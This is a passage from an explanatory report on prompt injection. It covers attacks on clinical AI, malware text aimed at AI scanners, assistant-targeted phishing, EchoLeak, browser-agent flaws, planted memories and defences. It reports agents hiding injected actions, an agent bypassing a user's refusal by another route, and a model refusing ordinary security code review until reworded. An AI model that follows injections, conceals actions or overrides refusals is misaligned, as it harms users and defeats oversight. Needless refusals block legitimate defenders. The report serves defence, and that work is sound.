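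A false claim is also more persuasive when its source looks legitimate. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in The Lancet Digital Health, which used 3.4 million prompts according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Errors in realistic hospital discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations. An attacker who imitates a clinical document therefore has an advantage over one who writes an ordinary forum post.

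### Scans and surgical video

Work on medical images began earlier. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound, photographs of melanomas and tissue slides. They told models to report the organ as healthy, placing the instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown before it.

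| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text so faint or small that a person could easily miss it was about as effective as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective on the two Claude models. All four models are now old, and even without an attack they made too many errors to be suitable for diagnosis.

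In a July 2026 follow-up, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on surgical video. They laid false text over 100 clips and asked the models about findings such as bleeding, polyps and sponges left in the patient. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Gemini's answers sometimes included a warning that the text did not match the picture.

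In the tests on bleeding, the overlaid text was a false finding rather than a command, so those results belong with the invented trials. It made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even a crude fake prescription could sway some models that read medical images.

### Answers that look normal

A doctor might catch a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant patient, but other manipulated answers are harder to spot. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 real discharge letters and gave the letters to Gemma-3-27B, an open-weights model from Google. In one attack, the model was asked to summarise the patient's illnesses, but the hidden instructions were to leave out the diagnoses and reassure the reader. For a patient with kidney cancer,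 the model wrote a pleasant paragraph that didn't mention the cancer.

Another attack promoted nifedipine, an ordinary blood-pressure drug. The model never recommended it from the clean letters, but did so in 35 of 50 cases with one version of the injection and in all 50 with another. Nifedipine is a reasonable choice for many patients, so this attack is closer to the biased shopping advice than to the thalidomide test. With the less successful version, the model often revealed the injection's influence by citing a prescribing note from the institution.

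Two physicians read a sample of the answers without seeing the letters, and flagged almost none of those with missing diagnoses. A doctor who knew the patient or opened the record would be far more likely to notice that the answer had left out the cancer.

### Safeguards for clinical use

#### Protecting the route to the model

Since Lee and colleagues' attack altered the message in transit, one defence is to secure the route between the user and the model. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, did this in an application that writes medical reports, including a judgement on whether the patient has Covid-19. In the original design, a user could alter the request that the browser sent to the server. The new design made this impossible.

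This protection comes from the system's design and doesn't depend on the model's behavior, but it may be hard to copy in a chatbot. A report writer can use records on the server, whereas a chatbot must rely on text from the patient's browser, which a malicious extension can change before it is encrypted.

Kearns's redesign was less effective against text already in the data. Across five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate of attacks fell from 31% to 10% through poisoned reference records and from 42% to 25% through free-text fields. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Kearns concludes that something other than the language model has to check the clinical findings.

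#### Checking the recommendation

An ordinary lookup in a drug database could do some of the checking, because a database does not follow instructions in a patient's letter. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, on the Lancet Digital Health study, also calls for built-in checks on medical claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related system, in which a second agent looks for banned drugs and sends the answer back for up to three further attempts. In the same work, GPT-5.3 found that a drug had been withdrawn and still recommended it, so giving a model safety information is not enough without a way to enforce it. However, *Trust but Verify* tested models' own mistakes, not errors caused by injections.

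The effectiveness of such a check depends on what it compares. A list of banned drugs would miss thalidomide, which doctors still prescribe for some cancers, unless the software also had a record of the patient's pregnancy. The list would also miss nifedipine. Ginseng for diabetes might pass too, since the main danger is that the patient delays proper treatment, and a drug database can't detect that or a missing diagnosis.

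#### Using more AI

Several teams have tested using models to block these attacks, with uneven results. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model supervise the first, and also told the models to behave ethically. Neither measure worked on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the input, which lowered the success rate of altered instructions by 33 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 6 on Llama-3.3-70B.

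In *MPIB*, a small model that removed commands from users' questions reduced the average rate of severe harm across the 13 models from 80% to 69%. A combined defence for questions and documents reduced the average rate for poisoned documents from 28% to 24%. With this defence, Meditron-70B, a medical model, refused 34% of harmless questions, up from 16%. Lee, Jang and Choi describe these defences as diagnostic tools, unfit for real clinics.

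Hauke and colleagues instead built a monitor that translates the model's internal activity into sentences, which a second model reads for signs of manipulation. The monitor detected 90–98% of the attacks that removed diagnoses from letters, compared with 2–4% when the second model read only the answers. But it detected only 14% of the attacks in the nifedipine version that had succeeded every time. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it, and it requires access to the model's internals, which hospitals using a commercial chatbot do not have.

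#### Clinician review

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, propose that a clinician approve any important action, such as changing a medication list. They also propose screening imported notes and limiting what the assistant can do. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved documents came from. Neither proposal has been tested in trials, and Goh and colleagues say theirs still needs validation in real health systems.

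*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, provides some evidence on how reliably clinicians reject bad advice, though it did not involve an attack. Evaluators judged 115 of nearly 1,500 AI responses potentially harmful. Clinicians appeared to have followed the advice fully in 25 of those cases and partly in another 42. They did not act on it in the remaining 48. Clinicians therefore fully rejected fewer than half of the potentially harmful responses, and these were ordinary errors that nobody had designed to look convincing.

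The physicians in Hauke and colleagues' test did not have the source record, and reviewers would probably do better with it beside the answer. Checking the record takes time, though, and people often use the assistant to save time. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, patients talked to a chatbot directly, and no clinician reviewed its answers.

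## Hidden text aimed at AI security tools

Companies also use language models to check code and email for threats, and attackers have begun to write text aimed at those models. IT Brew cites a 2026 report by the security company Mimecast in which 55% of the organisations surveyed used AI to detect threats, up from 46% the year before. That figure probably includes older kinds of AI as well as language models.

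### Why an attacker can influence the scanner

A traditional virus scanner searches files for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. A sandbox runs a program in isolation and records what it does. Neither tool interprets English, so an attacker cannot influence it by putting a sentence in the file.

An AI scanner can read the sentence, and its model may obey it for the same reason that assistants obey instructions in web pages. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, an article for the software security company JFrog, Cohen (2026) describes scanners that paste the suspect file straight after the instruction to analyse it.

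The attacker can also put text where only the model processes it. Computers skip a program's comments, which are notes programmers write for one another, and email software does not display text that the sender has hidden. Text added in these places therefore does not stop the malware from working or change how the phishing message looks.

Attackers use hidden text to tell the model to report a safe result, to provoke it into refusing so that it gives no verdict, or to dilute the malicious content with a large amount of harmless text. Dilution involves no instruction, so it is not strictly prompt injection. Provoking a refusal is a borderline case because the text may contain instructions, but the attack works only if the model refuses to follow them.

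### Telling the model that a file is safe

In early June 2025 someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded an unfinished piece of malware to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious code. It contained an instruction for an AI model to forget its task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research describes the file as the first documented malware of its kind. According to its *In the Wild* (2025), the instruction failed on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. According to its *AI Evasion* (2025), the model in Check Point's analysis system classified the file as malicious and flagged the attempted injection. The instruction's wording was crude and parts of the program did nothing useful, so this failure is weak evidence about what a more capable attacker could do.

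Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a larger test. Customers had uploaded scripts to Workers, Cloudflare's service for running other people's code. Some of these scripts contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, claiming that the code was harmless. Cloudflare added similar notices to 100 scripts it already knew to be malicious or abusive, and had seven unnamed models judge them.

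Twenty notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. The other six models' rates changed by between −5 and +10 percentage points. With 1,000 notices, all three flagship models caught more of the scripts than with none, apparently because so many claims of innocence looked suspicious. Every script in the test was malicious, so the results do not show how often the models would flag harmless scripts that contain notes for AI tools.

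Cloudflare also reports that average detection fell from 67% to 53% when notices made up a tiny share of the file, and concludes that subtle notices work best. File size probably explains most of that drop. A few notices make up a tiny share of a file only if the file is large, and the models missed most of the malicious code in the largest files even without notices. Among files of similar size, adding as many as 20 notices lowered detection by at most about seven points.

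False comments had even less effect on models that look for security flaws in ordinary code. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 flawed code samples with different sets of comments, including false claims that a security team had already approved the code. The misleading comments changed detection rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. With 100 samples, a real drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Thornton also wrote the comments only once, whereas a determined attacker would refine them against a particular model.

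*ALIBI* (2026) found that leading models routinely rejected direct instructions, but a false explanation of the malware's purpose still changed their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the malware benign in 85.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 Pro tended to downgrade it to suspicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 often rated it as less severe.

The difference may come from what the model has to judge. Comments in the code don't change whether a flaw lets a stranger read a database. But a program that copies a user's files and sends them elsewhere could be a backup tool or malware, so its stated purpose is relevant evidence, and the attacker can write that statement.

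### Provoking a refusal

An attacker can also benefit if the model gives no answer. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and full disks. SentinelLABS believes the messages were meant to make an AI analyzing the malware stop early or refuse to continue, but it reports no test of them on a model. It links the malware with high confidence to attackers aligned with North Korea.

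The Hades attacks of June 2026 exploited models' safety rules. Hades was a wave of malware that stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers. It appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of software packages. JFrog (2026) identifies Hades as a variant of Shai-Hulud, a family of malware that spreads through such packages. The wider campaign had reached 37 PyPI packages, including tools for genetics research, by the time Socket published *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*.

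Socket, a company that scans software packages, found that the main malicious file opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety rules. According to SC Media, the comment included a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. A model that refused this request might never analyse the malware below the comment.

Socket warns that the comment could disrupt poorly designed AI scanners, but names no models and gives no success rate. It says its own AI scanner recognised one of the new packages as malicious. That package did not include the file with the comment, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can withstand the comment.

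The security company StepSecurity (2026) describes the Hades text differently, as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) repeats that description. Zscaler also lists two versions of the malicious file, so the text may have varied between packages.

#### What JFrog found when it tested a sample

Cohen ran the best available test, using a Shai-Hulud file that apparently came from a JavaScript package rather than one of the Python packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Cohen gave it to several models in chatbots, through APIs, inside a coding agent and on a local computer.

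| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode tested, including the chatbot and Claude Code |
| Gemini | Blocked through the API, but caught the malware in the chatbot |
| ChatGPT | Caught the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Caught the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen, on a local computer | Caught the malware and the planted text |

Cohen attributes the blocked answers to a guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The model had often begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. The attacker had kept the model from delivering its verdict without fooling it about the file.

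Cohen doesn't give the model versions or the number of attempts, and notes that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes one informal trial in which a user gave a Hades file to Anthropic's Fable model and the chat paused.

In an earlier experiment, however, text about weapons had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that the model recognised inert text of this sort as unused code or prompt injection in all seven tests. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three attempts when given readable code that behaved like malware. The effect of the weapons text may therefore depend on a particular guardrail or wording. A scanner built on these models might also refuse to examine plain malware that contains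 no trick.

### Diluting phishing emails with harmless text

Filler text is an old way to get past spam filters. A simple filter might score an email by its share of suspicious words. For example, a phishing email might have 40 visible words, eight of which are suspicious, such as "expires" and "reward", for a share of 20%. If the sender hides 360 words of a bedtime story in the message, the share falls to 2%, but the recipient sees the same email.

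This practice is known as text salting. Between April and July 2026, Barracuda counted more than a million such phishing emails in a campaign that lured shoppers with gift cards and expiring reward points. The hidden text included stories, casual conversation and project notes. Barracuda argues that this filler can change how a language model interprets an email's purpose, even though such models do not simply count suspicious words. Models often receive an email's source code with no indication of which parts are invisible.

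Barracuda, which sells mail filters, does not report how many of the emails got past a filter, AI-based or not. The count also cannot establish that the senders were targeting language models, since the same filler would be useful against older filters.

Sublime Security, another email security company, found hidden text that included an Adidas newsletter and an entire romance novel. Luke Wescott, its threat detection engineer, told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but could imagine a situation in which it would. Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week. This is compatible with Barracuda's figure of a million because a single case can involve a very large number of emails.

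There is better evidence that dilution works on code. In Cloudflare's test, the models caught nearly all the malicious scripts of modest size but fewer than one in five of the largest, which consisted mostly of harmless code. Dilution may not fully explain this result, because Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of the scripts to fit the models' limits and may have cut the malicious part out of some of them.

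### Defences for code scanners and mail filters

#### Never treat a missing verdict as a pass

To defend against provoked refusals, a scanner should let a file through only if the model explicitly calls it clean and the other checks agree. Cohen and Zscaler both advise sending a file to further analysis when the model refuses to examine it. The same rule should cover garbled or incomplete answers, which some of Cloudflare's flagship models produced when a script contained 1,000 notices.

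This rule could flag legitimate genetics software that triggers a refusal because it mentions dangerous viruses. An attacker could also submit many files that trigger refusals to overwhelm the people who review them. Zscaler also recommends a waiting period before anyone can install a newly released package, which would give slower checks time to finish.

#### Judge the email that the recipient would see

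For salted emails, a filter can display the message as an email program would and analyze only the visible text, so the hidden bedtime story does not affect the result. Barracuda also recommends comparing the visible message with its source code, since a large amount of hidden text is suspicious. Hidden text is not proof of phishing, because legitimate newsletters often hide a line of preview text.

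The filter should still report or remove what it finds in the hidden part. If it ignores that part, it could deliver an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI assistant.

#### Keep checks that do not read natural language

Socket notes that ordinary detection methods still work on the Hades files, because a comment about weapons does not change what the code does. One warning sign in the file Cohen tested was a script that ran during installation, even though the package should have contained only type definitions (descriptions of data for programmers). A simple rule can catch that without a language model.

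These checks can also miss malware. VirusTotal's signature scanners still did not detect the Mac malware with fake system messages when SentinelLABS published its analysis, and the sample Check Point studied contained several tests for whether it was running in a sandbox.

Provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, is also useful but not enough on its own. In May 2026 attackers took over part of a legitimate project's build system and published 84 malicious files in six minutes, all with valid provenance. Zscaler therefore warns against treating provenance as proof of safety.

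#### Remove comments, but do not discard them

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before a model reviews the code, which removes notices to AI reviewers and text like that in Hades. Cloudflare calls this highly effective but gives no results. Thornton tested it and found that weaker models caught fewer flaws without comments, because honest comments help explain what code should do.

A scanner could avoid some of this loss by having a model judge the code without its comments while a separate check searches the comments for text addressed to an AI. Cohen argues that such text is a warning sign whatever the model concludes about the rest of the file. Removing comments does not help against a false explanation placed elsewhere in a program, as in *ALIBI*, or against large amounts of harmless code.

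#### Ask for evidence that other software can check

A bare label such as "benign" gives a reviewer no evidence to check. A scanner could require the model to identify the lines that support its verdict, then use ordinary software to confirm that those lines exist and run. The software check is necessary because models can invent evidence, as they did for fake products in Luo and Chen's shopping tests.

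*ALIBI* recommends separating facts that software has verified, such as which functions a program calls, from any text the attacker could have written. Telling the model to distrust self-justifying text was not enough, since the model still judged 42.9% of samples benign.

Thornton's most successful defence also supplied outside evidence. It gave the models a list of suspected problems to verify, produced by static-analysis tools, which search code for known kinds of flaw without running it. The models then found 96.9% of the flaws, including 47% of those they had previously missed. However, Thornton had used such tools to confirm that every flaw in the test was detectable, so this defence would probably work less well on real code.

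### When safety rules block defenders

Refusing to explain live malware may protect the public when a chatbot is talking to a stranger, but in a security tool it leaves the malware unexamined. Cohen warns that making models more cautious gives attackers "a more reliable off switch". Escalating refusals prevents the file from getting through, but the security team still loses the model's analysis.

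Defenders can run into this problem even when there is no attacker. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Katie Moussouris's account of Claude Fable 5 refusing to review code for security issues. The researchers then asked it to fix the code, and used the output to build scripts that tested the fixes. If rewording a request can change whether a model helps, its refusals will block some honest users and stop few determined attackers.

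One possible answer is for an AI company to verify antivirus firms and package libraries, then give them separate access to a model that analyses malware without interruption. The company would have to watch for stolen or misused accounts, and volunteers who maintain small projects might not qualify. Such access might also fail against Hades if it relaxed only the rules on malware, because the planted text concerned biological and nuclear weapons. Malware analysts do not need help with those weapons, so the company has good reason to keep its rules on them.

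A guardrail could instead give more weight to the scanner's answer. A scanner can report that a file steals passwords and opens with a weapons request without explaining how to make a weapon. Users might disguise real requests as files for analysis, but a company could reduce that risk by limiting the answer to a verdict, line numbers and a short reason, which would leave little room for harmful instructions.

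Security teams can also keep a second model from another developer to read files that the first one refuses. In Cohen's test, three of the five models read the whole file, including one running on a local computer, where no outside company's guardrail could interrupt it. But such a backup may be less capable. The open models in Thornton's study found 53–72% of the flaws in ordinary code, compared with 89–96% for the commercial ones.

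## Turning an assistant's access and trust against its user

If an employee's AI assistant can already open a company's files, an attacker may be able to steal them just by sending the assistant a message, without having to get malware past the company's scanners.

The assistant would then be a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models. In a standard example, a compiler, which is a program that turns source code into working software, has permission to write to a company's billing records. A user who lacks that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the records. The computer checks whether the compiler may write to the file, but not whose request it is carrying out.

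An email assistant can fail in the same way. The user has connected it to the mailbox, so it opens only messages that the user is allowed to open. The injection doesn't crack a password or violate an access rule, and the mail server's records show an authorised account making ordinary requests.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is the person or organisation that a program acts for. Chu sorted the papers alone, and the cause is broad enough to fit almost any injection.

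### Three conditions for a leak

An injection can leak private data only when the assistant has access to that data, reads content from outsiders, and can send information out. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the leak.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook because an assistant that cannot send email may still load an image or open a web page, and the address it requests can contain the stolen data. Developers can limit the assistant to a list of approved sites, but Willison warns that this fails if an attacker can rent space on one of those sites.

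The three conditions apply only to data leaks. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete a file or mislead its user after reading a single hostile email.

### Phishing in the assistant's voice

In October 2026 Barracuda reported phishing emails with one lure for the recipient and another for the recipient's assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that judge senders by reputation. The recipient saw a locked attachment and its password. Hidden text could lead an assistant to describe the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary, which could prompt a user who had ignored the email to return to it.

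Another of Barracuda's examples was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee who made the change could end up paying the attacker. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the fraudulent request then becomes the assistant's own recommendation. The summary also removes clues that might have exposed the email, such as an odd sender's address or clumsy wording. Arntz quotes the developer Apollo Raines, who says people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

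Real attackers sent these emails, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and neither account names a victim or an assistant that followed the instructions. Arntz notes that hidden text reaches the model in some email tools but not in others.

The idea was already known in July 2025, when 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, published a researcher's test in which hidden text in an email made Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary, with a phone number to call. The same month, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported attacks that hid malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

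### Sellers who exploit what the assistant knows

A seller can also use the assistant's trusted position without committing fraud. Proactive agents use the user's notes, history and preferences to make suggestions without being asked. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a company could influence such an agent by writing only the content attached to its own product.

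The company knew its product but nothing about the user, while the agent had information about both. The injection therefore contained general instructions that would work on anyone: favour this product, connect it to what you know about the user, and offer to help with the next step. The agent supplied the personal details, which the company never saw, so a leak detection system would have found nothing.

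GPT-5 acted as the agent in three test environments, with six models playing the users. Each user chose among three products or rejected them all.

| Environment | Users chose the product without the injection | Users chose it with the injection |
|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the agent can read the user's notes | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL, where the agent decides when to step in | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim, where the agent recalls stored memories | 27.0% | 60.6% |

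Connecting the product to the user's personal details mattered most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an injection that only promoted the product got it chosen in 43.8% of runs. Adding the instruction to use personal details raised this to 79.9%, while adding only the offer of help lowered it to 34.0%. Wang and colleagues then replayed some of the agent's proposals to the simulated users. Doubling the length of a proposal without the personal connection raised acceptance only from 55.8% to 60.5%. Proposals with the connection were shorter than both the original and doubled versions, and users accepted 90.7% of them.

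The gain in PARE is partly due to a weak baseline. Without the injection, the agent almost never connected the product to the user's details, so the injection both made it personalise its advice and changed whose product it favoured. In ProPerSim, the agent made that connection in 36% of runs even without the injection, and the gain was the smallest of the three but still large, at about 34 percentage points.

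Models simulated all the users, and they may be easier to persuade than people. The product also always met the user's core requirements, though it was sometimes worse and more expensive than its rivals. In a separate test with conversations of up to five exchanges, full approval of the company's goal rose only from two to six of 25 tasks (8% to 24%).

### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

An assistant that uses its permissions to act can cause harm even if the user doesn't accept any of its advice. An early case involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox and put it into a link. The data was sent out only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July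 2024.

EchoLeak removed the need for that click. The security company Aim built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public documents. The attacker had no account at the target company and could only email an employee.

| Step | Control that should have stopped it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
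| The email arrived with instructions for Copilot | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The text resembled an ordinary business request |
| The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files | A barrier between outside mail and internal data | Copilot put both in the same context |
| Copilot wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter did not recognise every form of link |
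| The employee's software loaded the address as an image, which sent the data out | A rule limiting which sites can supply images | The rule allowed a Microsoft service that could pass requests on to other sites |
| The answer did not mention the email | A visible record of the sources used | Copilot followed an instruction to leave the email out |

All three conditions for a leak were present: the company's files, the outsider's email and the automatic image request. Copilot never exceeded the employee's permissions. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

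Although EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack, it depended on the employee using Copilot. The attacker had to wait for a question that would lead Copilot to retrieve the email, and could steal only what was in Copilot's context at that moment.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers did not have to act. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside mail, and that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of some answers. These changes address the first three steps in the table. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

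Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in the sense that it worked on a product in use. They did not reproduce the attack, so their ratings of possible defences are judgements, not test results. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table they rate that measure as failing to stop the leak. The text is more convincing, because Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email that never enters its context.

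A second demonstration, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with hidden instructions to search the inbox and visit a web address containing the results. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no known campaign against victims.

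*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports that researchers in 2026 got encoded instructions past filters in the live versions of xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. The instructions could take a user's conversation history from Grok and made Gemini produce content it normally refuses. According to the article, xAI had not acted by late August, and Google had only partly fixed the problem.

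### Browser agents

A browser agent can click and type on websites where its user is already logged in. Browsers normally enforce the Same-Origin Policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, so a malicious page cannot read a mailbox open in another tab. But an agent that works in both tabs can carry information between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft this way and recommends extending the policy to agents. Trail of Bits did not name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

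In July 2026 Manifold Security disclosed a different flaw, in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. Any other browser extension that could run a script on Claude's website could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click came from the user or from a script.

Anthropic had already responded to an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, this changed which tasks callers could request without restricting who could request them. Checking the task doesn't prevent a confused deputy attack when an unauthorized caller requests a permitted task.

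Anthropic wrote the nine prompts and the attacker writes no instructions, so this is not strictly prompt injection, although Manifold classifies it that way. The flaw was the same whether the extension used Opus, Sonnet or Fable, so training the model to resist injections would not have fixed it.

The Hacker News (2026) inspected the July release and found the faulty code still there, with no patch as of 14 July. The forged click had worked in Manifold's own test, but the coverage mentions no victims. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In the "Act without asking" mode, no approval box appeared, and Manifold raised its severity rating from 7.7 to 9.6.

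### Memories the user never sees

Another July 2026 finding shows how an email can influence an agent even after the user deletes the message. A planted memory is more useful to an attacker if the agent doesn't mention saving it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, didn't mention saving it and later acted on it. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback.

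The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on the agent OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory, but used a working mail server and inboxes that also contained harmless messages. They had trained a model to write the emails by having it practise on a similar agent of their own, so an amateur's first attempt would probably do worse.

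Personal agents usually hide their intermediate steps to keep the conversation readable. Many check the inbox on a schedule while the user is away and report only when something meets a condition the user set. After several weeks, an agent may have stored too many memories for the user to read.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a laboratory attack in which a planted memory causes an agent to invite the attacker's account to new calendar events. Private information leaks through the invitation itself, so blocking suspicious web addresses would not stop the attack.

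### Why approval prompts often fail

Asking the user to approve each sensitive action may not stop a confused deputy, because the user may never see the request. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that reach a page where an outside application requests access to an account. Injected text on the page leads the agent to press the approval button itself, granting access that the user's task did not require.

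Other users have turned the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users who do see permission prompts in its coding agent approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But in an Anthropic experiment, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a website that summarises the experiment. They caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

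Anthropic published its results to explain why an automated check was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. If Hyrax's figures are right, though, fatigue is only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, when showing fewer prompts would not have helped.

A likely reason is that the approval prompts leave out what a person needs to know. In 31 of the incident reports, users had approved something they could not properly judge, such as a routine-looking command to run a setup script that could contain anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask only whether to allow "this action", so the user has to guess what the action is. Even a clear description may not expose an injection. A request to send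 a file to an accountant looks the same whether it came from the user's instructions or from a stranger's email, so the prompt would also have to show the source.

Experience can make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust in agents that had done good work, but the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, which suggests that they were looking less closely.

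Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an agent's work is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it. Nobody had designed those defects to deceive users, but an attacker can deceive them deliberately. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) shows in laboratory tests on four models that an agent can carry out an injected instruction and leave no sign of it in its final answer. The concealment depends on the agent returning to the user's task afterwards, so that the user receives the expected result and has little reason to investigate.

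Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The study suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. That check is more reliable if the employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, because the assistant's summary may come from the attacker.

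Users could instead write rules in advance. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents that found such rules may not suit later situations. For example, a user might let an assistant share calendar events with colleagues without expecting that a stranger's email could make it add a guest. Neither rules nor prompts would do much against the sellers in Wang and colleagues' study, because the user knowingly approves the product for reasons the injection has shaped.

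## Training and filters that make models resist injected instructions

Because users often overlook or approve injected requests, developers also try to stop the model from following those requests. They can mark outside text before the model reads it, train the model to distrust it, filter it with separate software, or intervene while the model is working. These methods all make a successful injection less likely, but they don't rule it out.

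### Marking outside text

The cheapest method is to label a retrieved document so that the model can tell it apart from the developer's instructions. Microsoft researchers Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of doing this:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document. The developer's instructions tell the model to obey nothing between the markers.
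- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the label runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model decodes it while doing the task.

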